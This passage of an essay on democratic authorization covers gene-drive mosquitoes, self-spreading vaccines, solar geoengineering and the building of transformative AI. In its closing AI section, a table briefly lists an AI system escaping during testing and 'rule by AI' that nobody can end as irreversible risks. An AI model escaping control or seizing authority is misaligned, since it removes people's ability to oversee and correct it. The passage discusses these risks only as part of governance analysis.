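Problems arise when the developer also decides which risks to emphasise, who speaks for the village and when the village has agreed. Even when the staff are honest, a team with years of work at stake has a strong reason to treat hesitation as a need for more discussion rather than a refusal, and residents who hope for jobs or a better road may find it hard to say no.

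In a fairer arrangement, the researchers could present their plans and answer questions, while a university or public body with no stake in the result invited critics, organised the decision and published any objections. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city appointed a board to review recombinant DNA research, and Harvard had to persuade the board. The village would also need to know in advance what would count as a refusal and how long the researchers would have to wait before asking again.

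Similar conflicts of interest arise among the experts who advise governments. One member of a group advising the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) disclosed being the inventor on an active gene drive patent. The secretariat decided that the member could still take part objectively. Disclosure is useful in a large expert group, where other specialists can challenge a biased claim, but villagers often have nobody else present who can do so.

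### The halt in August 2025

Target Malaria's second release in Burkina Faso had more approvals than its first. Target Malaria (2025) reports that the national biosafety and environmental assessment agencies approved it in July 2025, and that an ethics committee and the communities at the field sites also agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. Kupferschmidt (2025) explains in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that these males would father almost only sons. Like the mosquitoes in the first release, they had no gene drive.

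A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project nationwide. The ministry said it had sealed the facilities and would destroy the remaining samples (APA News, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, 2025). A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* presents the halt as part of a dispute over sovereignty and ethics, but the ministry gave no reasons (Patinvoh, *Burkina*, 2025).

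The halt and the permits issued a month earlier came from the same government, whose rulers took power in a coup in 2022 and have not faced an election. Anyone who counted the permits as the country's consent therefore has to take the halt seriously too. If an unelected government can't speak for its people, Target Malaria never had national authorization. The ministry can still be criticised for giving no reasons, since neither the researchers nor the villagers could tell what would have met its objections.

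The release required the villagers' agreement, but that agreement was not enough to keep the project going. That is sensible for a technology that might spread beyond their villages, but it left people who wanted the research with no way to insist on it. The country has more than 12 million malaria cases and close to 30,000 malaria deaths a year, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*.

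The halt could work because the release did not involve a gene drive. If it had involved a homing drive, closing the laboratory 11 days later would probably have been too late.

### "Sought or obtained"

International rules cover consent less fully than many accounts of them suggest. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to consider introducing gene-drive organisms only after case-by-case risk assessments and with measures in place to limit harm. The request includes experimental releases, which matters because a trial of a homing drive could become a full release.

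Under the third condition, a government should see that the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities "is sought or obtained", where appropriate and in accordance with national circumstances and legislation. The text also lists "approval and involvement" as an alternative to consent. A government that went ahead after a community refused could argue that it had still sought consent. Under that reading, the condition requires little more than consultation.

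This ambiguity probably helped governments agree, but campaigners and journalists read the result differently. Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* quotes Jim Thomas of ETC Group, who said the decision "puts the power back in the hands of local communities". Grens, in *No Ban on Gene Drives*, reported the decision as a refusal to ban the technology, with case-by-case evaluation and local input. Her account is closer to the text, which contains neither a general ban nor a clear local veto. Thomas is right that the decision gives communities something to appeal to, but how much it helps them depends on their government.

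CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), a statement from a network of civil society groups, went further and called for global consent to gene drives. That would include neighbours whom a national decision leaves out. But the Convention's parties normally decide by consensus, so the government of a country without malaria could block a release that most African countries wanted. The United States would have no vote because it is not a party.

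In 2024, meetings of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. In its *Outcome Statement UN Convention on Biological Diversity* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports the research, welcomed the guidance as a turning point. The guidance can help regulators work out whether a drive might reach another species, but it can't help them decide whose agreement would make that risk acceptable.

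In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, considered a motion titled *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025). It covered modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread, including gene-drive organisms and altered communities of microbes. Members rejected the motion and adopted a policy on synthetic biology instead, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. Even the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025), which praised the policy, said it was "not a blanket endorsement". Rejecting the moratorium leaves the decision with governments and does not authorize anyone to release a drive.

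### What the 2026 meeting decided

Governments returned to the subject in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Their August draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), left several choices open, including whether to "remind" or "urge" countries to take a precautionary approach and whether to set up a new expert group. Third World Network (2026) complained that lack of time had left major differences unresolved. Target Malaria's account of the same talks, *CBD SBSTTA-28*, emphasised the repeated support for case-by-case, science-based assessment.

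The draft did include a plan to help countries build expertise, with free, prior and informed consent among its guiding principles. But the plan is voluntary, the principle applies "in accordance with national priorities and circumstances", and a footnote again allows "approval and involvement" in place of consent.

The meeting adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). The secretariat did not describe how governments had settled the disputed points or announce any new rule on consent to gene drives. Governments also agreed how a new permanent body on indigenous peoples and local communities would operate. That may give these groups more influence over future policy, which is different from a right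 to refuse a particular release.

### African states and the right to decide

Supporters and critics of gene drives both appeal to African sovereignty. Many African governments opposed a moratorium in 2018 because they did not want countries without malaria to block a possible remedy. Fredros Okumu argues on similar grounds that African countries should run their own tests. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) argues that a sovereign decision also requires the expertise to assess a drive, as well as rules on liability and redress. Okumu and the campaigners could agree on much of this, since a regulator that depends on the developer for all its evidence cannot approve or refuse a release with much confidence.

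By November 2026, SciDev.Net's *Malaria control* (2026) had framed the issue as who controls the risks, rules and use of gene drives as the research nears Africa. Sovereignty alone can't settle that, because a drive may cross borders. If one country has a sovereign right to release a homing drive and its neighbour has a sovereign right to keep it out, they can't both exercise their rights.

Tanzania may have to face this problem first. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) describes the modification drive that the country's researchers are working on as still at the laboratory stage. Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute said a release could be considered within five to seven years, after assessments and regulatory approval. The team has identified Ukerewe, an island in Lake Victoria, as a suitable site for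 trials, but boats cross the lake every day, and Tanzania shares it with Kenya and Uganda.

Under the Cartagena Protocol, the Convention's agreement on modified organisms, a country must notify and consult its neighbours if the organisms it releases may cross the border and seriously harm biodiversity, but it does not need their consent. Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda all belong to the East African Community and could agree to a stricter rule through it. Regional approval would include the people the mosquitoes are most likely to reach next without giving every government in the world a veto. It would still depend on countries remaining members. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States in January 2025, but mosquitoes can still fly between them and the remaining member countries.

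### What waiting would cost

Okumu, writing in Think Global Health, cited 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, which is about 1,670 a day. Existing methods are also becoming less effective. An expert quoted in Malaria Consortium's *Africa* (2026) called insecticide resistance the single biggest reason progress has stalled since 2015. Nets, the most familiar protection, do little for people who work outdoors in the evening.

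Suppose a drive has a 50 per cent chance of working and would prevent a third of these deaths if it worked. Each year of delay would then result in about 100,000 more deaths on average.

A year of consultation leads to more deaths only if it delays a drive that is otherwise ready. The Tanzanian team expects to need at least five years, which is enough time to ask villages, parliaments and neighbouring countries what evidence they would want and who could refuse. Malaria's high death toll is therefore a much better reason to start these discussions now than to skip them later. It also counts against a moratorium that stops laboratory research, because that would delay any useful drive. Meanwhile, other studies with less at stake can go ahead. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes a three-year project, announced in October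 2026, aimed at an invasive mosquito species.

### Vaccines that spread by themselves

Self-spreading vaccines would raise much the same question with a virus instead of a mosquito. Researchers add part of a dangerous virus to a milder one that passes between animals, so that vaccinating a few rats, for example, might protect many others and keep Lassa fever from reaching people. Spanish researchers tested the idea on rabbits on a small island off Menorca around 2000, and about half of the unvaccinated rabbits they checked later had antibodies. If each infected animal infects R others on average, and R is below 1, one vaccinated animal leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, including its own. With R = 0.8, that is five infections before the virus dies out. But viruses evolve, and if R rises above 1, the virus may persist and cross borders. The oral polio vaccine shows that this concern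 is realistic. Its weakened live virus can spread to people who never took the vaccine and, in rare cases, has regained the ability to paralyse. Health authorities accepted that risk because polio was worse, and they could usually stop an outbreak by vaccinating more people. Stopping an altered virus in wild rats would be much harder, so every country it could plausibly reach should have to agree before anyone releases it.

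## When does solar geoengineering need public authorization?

The particles used in solar geoengineering would fall out of the sky by themselves, whereas an altered virus could keep spreading long after researchers stopped releasing it. In stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, roughly 20 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, which cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026).

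The particles used in solar geoengineering stay in the atmosphere for only a year or two. If a government stopped its flights after a year, temperatures would soon return to roughly where they would have been without them. Some harm might still be permanent. Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. A farmer who lost his land after a failed monsoon would not get it back when the flights ended. But the cooling itself is much easier to undo than a gene drive, at least at first.

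### Why stopping becomes dangerous

Cooling lasts only while aircraft keep replacing the particles. If I is the mass they add each year and τ is the average time a particle stays up, the stratosphere holds a steady mass of

A = Iτ.

Once the flights stop, the mass of particles left after t years is A e^(−t/τ), where A is the mass when the flights stop and τ is the particles' average lifetime. With τ = 1 year, 37 per cent is left after one year and 5 per cent after three. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the warming that the particles had offset returns quickly. Climate scientists call this rapid warming termination shock.

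Suppose that greenhouse gases warm the planet by 0.25°C a decade and that a programme cancels all the new warming. If the programme ends suddenly, and two-thirds of the hidden warming returns within ten years, the results are:

| Years of operation | Warming hidden | Warming in the ten years after a sudden stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03°C | 0.27°C |
| 10 | 0.25°C | 0.42°C |
| 20 | 0.5°C | 0.58°C |
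| 40 | 1°C | 0.92°C |

Stopping a solar geoengineering programme after one year would make hardly any difference. If it stopped after 40 years, the planet would warm almost four times as fast as it would have without the programme. A parliament could still order the flights to stop at that point, but the threat of such rapid warming would leave it little real choice.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than people fear. The particles take months to fall, and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready to take over. Their argument is convincing for a crash or a strike, but less so for a war that lasts for years.

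Winding the programme down slowly would avoid the shock of stopping suddenly. Removing 1°C of cooling over 40 years would add 0.25°C of warming a decade. That might be tolerable if emissions had ended, but it would double the rate of warming if they had not. Experts who took part in the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) consistently described defensible deployment as accompanied by faster emission cuts.

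An expiry date, the usual safeguard, is dangerous for solar geoengineering. If permission lapsed in year 40 because a vote failed, the sudden halt could do more harm than the programme. Permission to begin should therefore include a plan to wind the programme down gradually if a renewal vote fails. Renewal votes should also come early, while it is still safe to stop.

### From computer models to deployment

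People could ask for permission at several stages. If all that mattered was who is exposed to the particles, the answer would be fairly simple:

| Stage | Who is exposed | Whose permission exposure would require |
|---|---|---|
| Computer modelling | Nobody | Nobody's, beyond the ordinary rules for research |
| Small outdoor experiment, using grams or kilograms | People near the site, very slightly | The local regulator and the host community |
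| Large test, meant to change the climate measurably | People in many countries | All the countries it could affect |
| Deployment | Nearly everyone | The same countries, with renewal and a plan for ending |

The large test is hard to separate from deployment. Average global temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from year to year. If the years vary independently, researchers who average n of them can detect a cooling d only when d is greater than about

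2 × 0.1 / √n.

A cooling of 0.05°C would take 16 years to distinguish from natural variation, while one as large as Pinatubo's would be detectable within a year. Rainfall in a single region varies far more, so its response would take longer to detect. A test large or long enough to show how people's harvests would change would effectively be a deployment. It therefore needs the same permission as a deployment, and much the same is true of a gene drive field trial.

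No small test can reveal what solar geoengineering would do to the climate or to ecosystems, as the ecologist Wolfgang Cramer is quoted as saying in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). But small experiments can answer narrower questions, such as whether particles clump together or damage ozone. If a material destroyed ozone much faster than expected, a test with a few kilograms might be enough to rule it out.

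### The slippery slope

Critics object to small experiments mainly because of what they might lead to. Researchers build careers on a technology, companies acquire patents, and politicians come to see the technology as an alternative to cutting emissions. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) argues that politicians can use outdoor experiments to build support and commit a country to a technological fix.

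The philosopher Daniel Callies replied to this argument in 2019, in *The Slippery Slope Argument against Geoengineering Research*. The argument succeeds only if research would probably lead to deployment and the deployment would be wrong. Callies found it unconvincing because people can often stop partway through such a process, and some deployments might be justified.

Research can also change how well people decide. Suppose that without it there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody eventually deploys, and that half of such deployments would do more harm than good. The chance of a harmful deployment is then 10 per cent. If research raises the chance of deployment to 30 per cent but only a quarter of deployments would be harmful, the chance of a harmful deployment falls to 7.5 per cent. If research instead raises the chance of deployment to 50 per cent, with the same quarter harmful, the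 chance of a harmful deployment rises to 12.5 per cent. The critics could therefore be right, but they need to show that research makes deployment much more likely, and nobody has good evidence on that.

Building a fleet may make deployment more likely than any other step before it, even though it exposes nobody to anything. Judge Breyer's point that officials are reluctant to tear down finished projects applies strongly to a hundred specialised aircraft with crews and contracts. A public vote should come before a government orders the aircraft, since a refusal would be much less likely by the first flight.

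### Refusing the research

In 2022 a group of scholars proposed an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. Governments that joined would refuse to fund the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents for it and never deploy it. Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky* reported that more than 400 scientists had signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

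Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and her colleagues set out a legal basis for the proposal in November 2026. They argue that precaution normally means holding back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable, but that any solar geoengineering programme large enough to produce this evidence would itself impose the risks. They also argue that taking part in research governance is no substitute for the power to decide, a fair criticism of projects that hold workshops but give participants no way to refuse.

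Supporters of research reply that refusing it leaves later decision-makers ignorant. Climatologist Alan Robock thinks anyone tempted to deploy solar geoengineering should know the consequences, though he told Scientific American that none of the scientists he knows in the field want to be working on it. Without the research, a government facing deadly heat in 2050 might still deploy it, using a worse material and without knowing how to stop. The Salata Institute (2024), a climate institute at Harvard, finds that moderate cooling consistently reduces climate risks in models, compared with the same warming without it. *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports that a leading scientist argued in September 2026 for treating the technology as a serious option.

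The two sides disagree less about some research than they appear to. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues would leave ordinary atmospheric and climate research unrestricted, which would still provide much of the knowledge later governments need. The main dispute is over outdoor experiments and engineering. A ban on these that later governments can lift seems reasonable while the public has hardly discussed the subject, but lifting it in 2050 would not recover the measurements missed in the meantime.

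### The Oxford Principles and the meaning of consent

Steve Rayner and four other British academics drew up five rules for geoengineering, known as the Oxford Principles, in 2009:

1. Regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. Let the public take part in decisions about it.
3. Disclose research and publish the results openly.
4. Have independent experts assess the impacts.
5. Settle the arrangements for governing it before any deployment.

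The second principle says researchers should "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people their work affects. If consent was not possible, a team that had only notified the neighbours could claim to have followed the principle, much as governments can say they "sought" consent to a gene drive.

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, pointed out in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) that people often demand consent for geoengineering without explaining what they mean by it. He compared several kinds of consent, including explicit, implicit and hypothetical. None fits deployment well. Explicit and implicit consent face the same obstacles as they do for any technology that affects the whole world. Hypothetical consent has a further problem here, because a reasonable farmer would want to know how deployment would affect local rain before agreeing, and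 climate models can't predict that.

Consent makes more sense for a small experiment than for deployment, because the host community is small enough to ask and can say no. For deployment, the realistic aim is authorization by bodies that represent the people affected.

### Who was asked, and who said stop

Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. The Swedish Space Corporation had agreed to launch the first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. That flight would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. In February, the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and three environmental groups wrote to object that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to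 develop. Harvard's advisory committee then recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the space corporation withdrew. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The Verge's *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* treats the project as a lesson in what happens when researchers don't consult communities. In spring 2024, Wake Smith, who studies the aircraft that stratospheric aerosol injection would need, counted no scientific field experiments on the technique in the stratosphere, according to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024).

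The Saami Council had no legal veto, and the balloon flight would have released no particles that could expose anyone. The Council objected to developing the technology at all. Reindeer herders have a strong interest in that question, but so does almost everyone else. The objection is therefore a better argument for a public decision on the whole programme than for a local veto over one flight. The case also shows that people can stop research before it leads to deployment.

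Researchers from the University of Washington had less trouble getting started in Alameda, California, in April 2024. They were working on marine cloud brightening, a different method that would spray sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more light. They tested a sprayer from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, now a museum, without trying to change any clouds. The museum had agreed, but city officials learned of the test only after it had begun and ordered a halt in May. The city's consultants found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the work resume, partly because members felt that the researchers had failed to keep them informed.

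E&E News later reported that the team had discussed a far larger test, over thousands of square miles of ocean. This supports the critics' worry about what a harmless first test might lead to. If the researchers had disclosed that plan at the start, the council could have considered both tests together.

In 2022 Luke Iseman, co-founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched two balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide from Baja California without asking anyone's permission. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. The company moved its launches to the United States and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* quotes Iseman's defence: "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it." He is right that nobody asked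 him whether he wanted climate change, but a farmer whose rain might fail didn't choose it either, and Iseman's argument would let each of them act on the other without permission. His appeal to an emergency is also weak, because a few balloons can't relieve an emergency.

Stardust Solutions, founded in 2023 and based near Tel Aviv, is far more capable. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group that opposes the technology, describes the company's latest funding round as the largest ever for solar geoengineering experiments. It also reports that Stardust plans to release its own reflective particles from aircraft at about 18 kilometres, starting in 2026, at an undisclosed location. Stardust wants its system to be deployable by 2030, according to *SRM Governance Horizons* by DSG, a non-profit that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering.

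Stardust has said it would deploy only for governments. If it keeps that promise, governments would still make the final decision, but about a system that private investors had paid for and hoped to profit from. Some of its staff have begun publishing their work. *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study, discloses that three of its authors work for the company. Such publication partly meets the third Oxford Principle. A secret test site would go against it and leave the people nearby unable to object.

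The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes bills in many US state legislatures from 2024 to 2026 to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment. Tennessee and Florida passed bans. DSG blames some of the bills on misinformation, including the conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray chemicals on the public. Elected legislators are entitled to refuse an experiment even when some of their reasons are bad, though researchers may correct them and ask again.

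### What international law requires

No treaty deals specifically with stratospheric aerosol injection. The closest is the 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification, known as ENMOD. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, explain that the first Soviet proposal would have effectively banned the technology, but the United States insisted on weaker wording. Lawyers generally don't regard the final treaty as an obstacle to solar geoengineering.

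In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small scientific studies in controlled settings. The request is not binding. States also have a general duty to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. This duty gives an injured country grounds for complaint afterwards, but it does not clearly give countries at risk a right to block the activity in advance.

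Switzerland has twice tried to get the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members meet, to address solar geoengineering. In 2019 it proposed a resolution calling for an assessment of geoengineering, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and others opposed it. In 2024 it proposed a second resolution to set up a group of experts. African governments, whose environment ministers had called the year before for the technology not to be used, feared that such a group would make it more respectable. Switzerland withdrew both drafts. The failures left no international body with a mandate to authorize or forbid deployment.

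The UN Environment Programme reopened the question in a working paper in May 2026. It found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but described continued research under global oversight as prudent. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues criticise that conclusion because research would go ahead before anyone had the power to refuse, and that power might never be established.

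### Could a rogue actor do it?

Without an international rule, much depends on who can act alone. *The Geoengineering Put* treats solar geoengineering as cheap enough for a single country to deploy, and adds that a credible threat to deploy it might push other countries into joining. If dozens of governments could each deploy it, the unilateralist's curse would make a mistaken deployment likely.

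In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) find that far fewer actors could deploy it. They consider a programme that cools the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which they regard as unwise. It would need one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and roughly a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist. The direct cost would be tens of billions of dollars a year, which the very richest individuals could perhaps pay for a while. But only about ten countries could build the aircraft, and the manufacturers depend too heavily on their governments to defy them. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could continue the programme against strong opposition.

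A rogue actor could not rely on secrecy to carry out solar geoengineering. Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* describes a programme that would need 4,000 unusually high flights in its first year. In November 2026, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* reported a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

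Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider another route, in which environmental groups or other private actors release many small balloons. If each carried a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, releasing even one million tonnes of sulphur a year would take about two billion balloons, or one a day from each of 5.5 million people. Governments would therefore have time to notice.

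These findings make the prospect of a lone billionaire acting much less worrying, but they don't make deployment more legitimate. If only two governments can act against everyone else's wishes, people in the other countries have little protection unless those two disagree. Smaller programmes would also need fewer aircraft, so more countries could start one.

### Three simulated crises

For a project led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and colleagues ran three two-day crisis simulations of how governments might negotiate. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes how 35 academics, policy experts, practitioners and members of civil society played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines. In all three simulations, the participants failed to agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol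 injection.

Sovereignty and rivalry drove the talks more than the climate did. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. They often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on, and misinformation made agreement harder. Players whose countries could not produce or check evidence were unable to take part on equal terms.

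Role-play is a good way to find loopholes. If experienced people can think of calling a deployment "research" within two days, diplomats surely would too. A rule based on a flight's purpose is therefore weak. A limit on the mass of particles a country may release each year would be harder to evade, but monitors would have to be able to check compliance. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) examines whether engineered particles could help with problems such as telling one country's contribution from another's, with the data going into a public database.

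The simulations are much weaker evidence of how likely a real agreement is. Even if real talks had a 50 per cent chance of success, three out of three would fail one time in eight. The players also had only two days, while governments took nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea convention. They did not have to answer to voters or live with the results, and the organizers had set the scene to resemble today's tensions. In *Exploring failure and frustration*, a 2026 BISA conference session, the team explained that it wanted to find points of failure rather than push players towards an ideal solution. Young and Ina Möller have also argued that researchers should take rivalry between countries as their starting point. None of this makes the results wrong, but a team with other assumptions might have designed a game that was easier to settle.

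The money came from ARIA, a British government agency. Its £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate also includes outdoor experiments. ARIA concludes that the world needs more independent research and monitoring, but the loopholes the players found would be at least as good a reason for stricter limits on research.

### Who attends the meetings

The real discussions involve a narrower range of people than the simulated ones tried to represent. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, organized it.

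Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati, two of DSG's leaders, helped run a session at the Reykjavik summit and left uneasy. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, they write that people from the Global South and the places most vulnerable to climate change made important contributions but were a small share of attendees. Reykjavik is expensive and hard to reach for much of the world. Newcomers with money and technical skill were also entering the field quickly. A few days earlier, participants at the Arctic Circle Assembly in the same city had asked what consent would mean for Arctic communities and how those communities could influence research plans before the work began. Peterson and Talati found those questions less prominent at the summit.

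Travel grants and cheaper venues would improve such meetings and probably change which experiments researchers propose, but they would not give the participants authority to approve an experiment. A herder from Niger who flew to Reykjavik could describe what a change in the rains would do to her animals, but people in Niger would not have chosen her to accept that risk for them.

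## Does building transformative AI need a democratic mandate?

A solar geoengineering programme would clearly begin when the first aircraft took off. Companies are building transformative AI through a series of smaller decisions, some much easier to reverse than others. A company first trains a system by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. It can then let customers use the system on the company's computers, publish the weights for anyone to download, or use the system for AI research. Companies and governments can also let AI systems make decisions that people used to make.

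| Decision | What people can still do afterwards | What they may be unable to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable system | Delete the weights or lock them away | Theft of the weights, or an escape during testing |
| Deploying it from the company's computers | Withdraw the model | Whatever customers have already done with it |
| Publishing its weights | Stop offering the download | Copies on other people's computers |
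| Automating AI research | Give the work back to people | Systems that nobody understands well enough to control |
| Handing over authority | Take it back, while people still have the skill and power to do so | Rule by AI, or by its owners, that nobody can end |

The US government reversed a deployment on 12 June 2026, when it forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls to do this, and Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Anything customers had built with them before the withdrawal would have kept working, but nobody could use the models themselves against the government's wishes.

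No government could do the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese company Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. If it removed too little, it can publish a safer version, but it can't replace the copies people already have. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still limit the risks of published models, but only at the right chokepoints. For instance, restricting the chips that large models run on might reduce their use without recalling any copies.

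Automating AI research could leave too little time for a public decision. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation speeds up research enough that the next takes only 70 per cent as long. The fourth generation then takes about four months, the fifth three and the sixth two. A referendum that took nine months to organise could be held before the first generation was finished. If preparations began when work on the fourth generation did, developers would have finished the sixth by about polling day. These figures are invented, but if research speeds up in this way, the public has to be asked before the acceleration begins.

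### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 others.

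The case for asking the public begins with the risk that developers impose on everyone else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, pointed out that the developers see a significant chance of human extinction. Even if everyone survived, the changes superintelligence brought might be permanent. Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that people would keep their freedoms only if whoever controlled superintelligence let them. The most powerful person in the world today is not vastly more powerful than the tenth most powerful, but superintelligence could create such a gap.

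Transformative AI differs from most dangerous products because its effects could be permanent and it could concentrate power. A harmful drug can kill people who trusted it, but selling the drug doesn't give its maker the power to stop a government from banning it.

Like the demand for "broad societal consensus" on edited embryos, the statement's second condition doesn't specify how many people would have to agree, in which countries, or who would decide whether they had. The first condition is difficult in another way, because scientists would have to be confident about superintelligence before anyone had built it, reasoning from weaker systems much as gene-drive researchers reason from caged mosquitoes. Requiring both conditions favours inaction, which is defensible as long as people can later lift the prohibition.

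### What the polls asked

Campaigners often use polls as evidence of what the public would authorize. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a poll whose respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, including claims that it would bring enormous benefits and extreme risks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent then said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

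The institute's president, Max Tegmark, subtracted the 5 per cent of respondents who supported fast, unregulated development and concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But 16 per cent of respondents would have let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16 per cent were ambivalent. The institute's Anthony Aguirre said that developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and that the institute had. But its poll surveyed only 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people.

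Other pollsters have since asked narrower questions, including Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), Quinnipiac University (2026) and AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre. All the respondents were American.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
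|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once safe and controllable |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026; adults | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not?" | 13% yes, 74% no |
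| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

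Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute also asked about banning a local data centre, describing the ban the same way each time. The ban attracted 57 per cent support when the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, but only 38 per cent when the alternative came with safeguards. A government that wanted a particular answer from a referendum could probably get it by choosing which alternative to put on the ballot.

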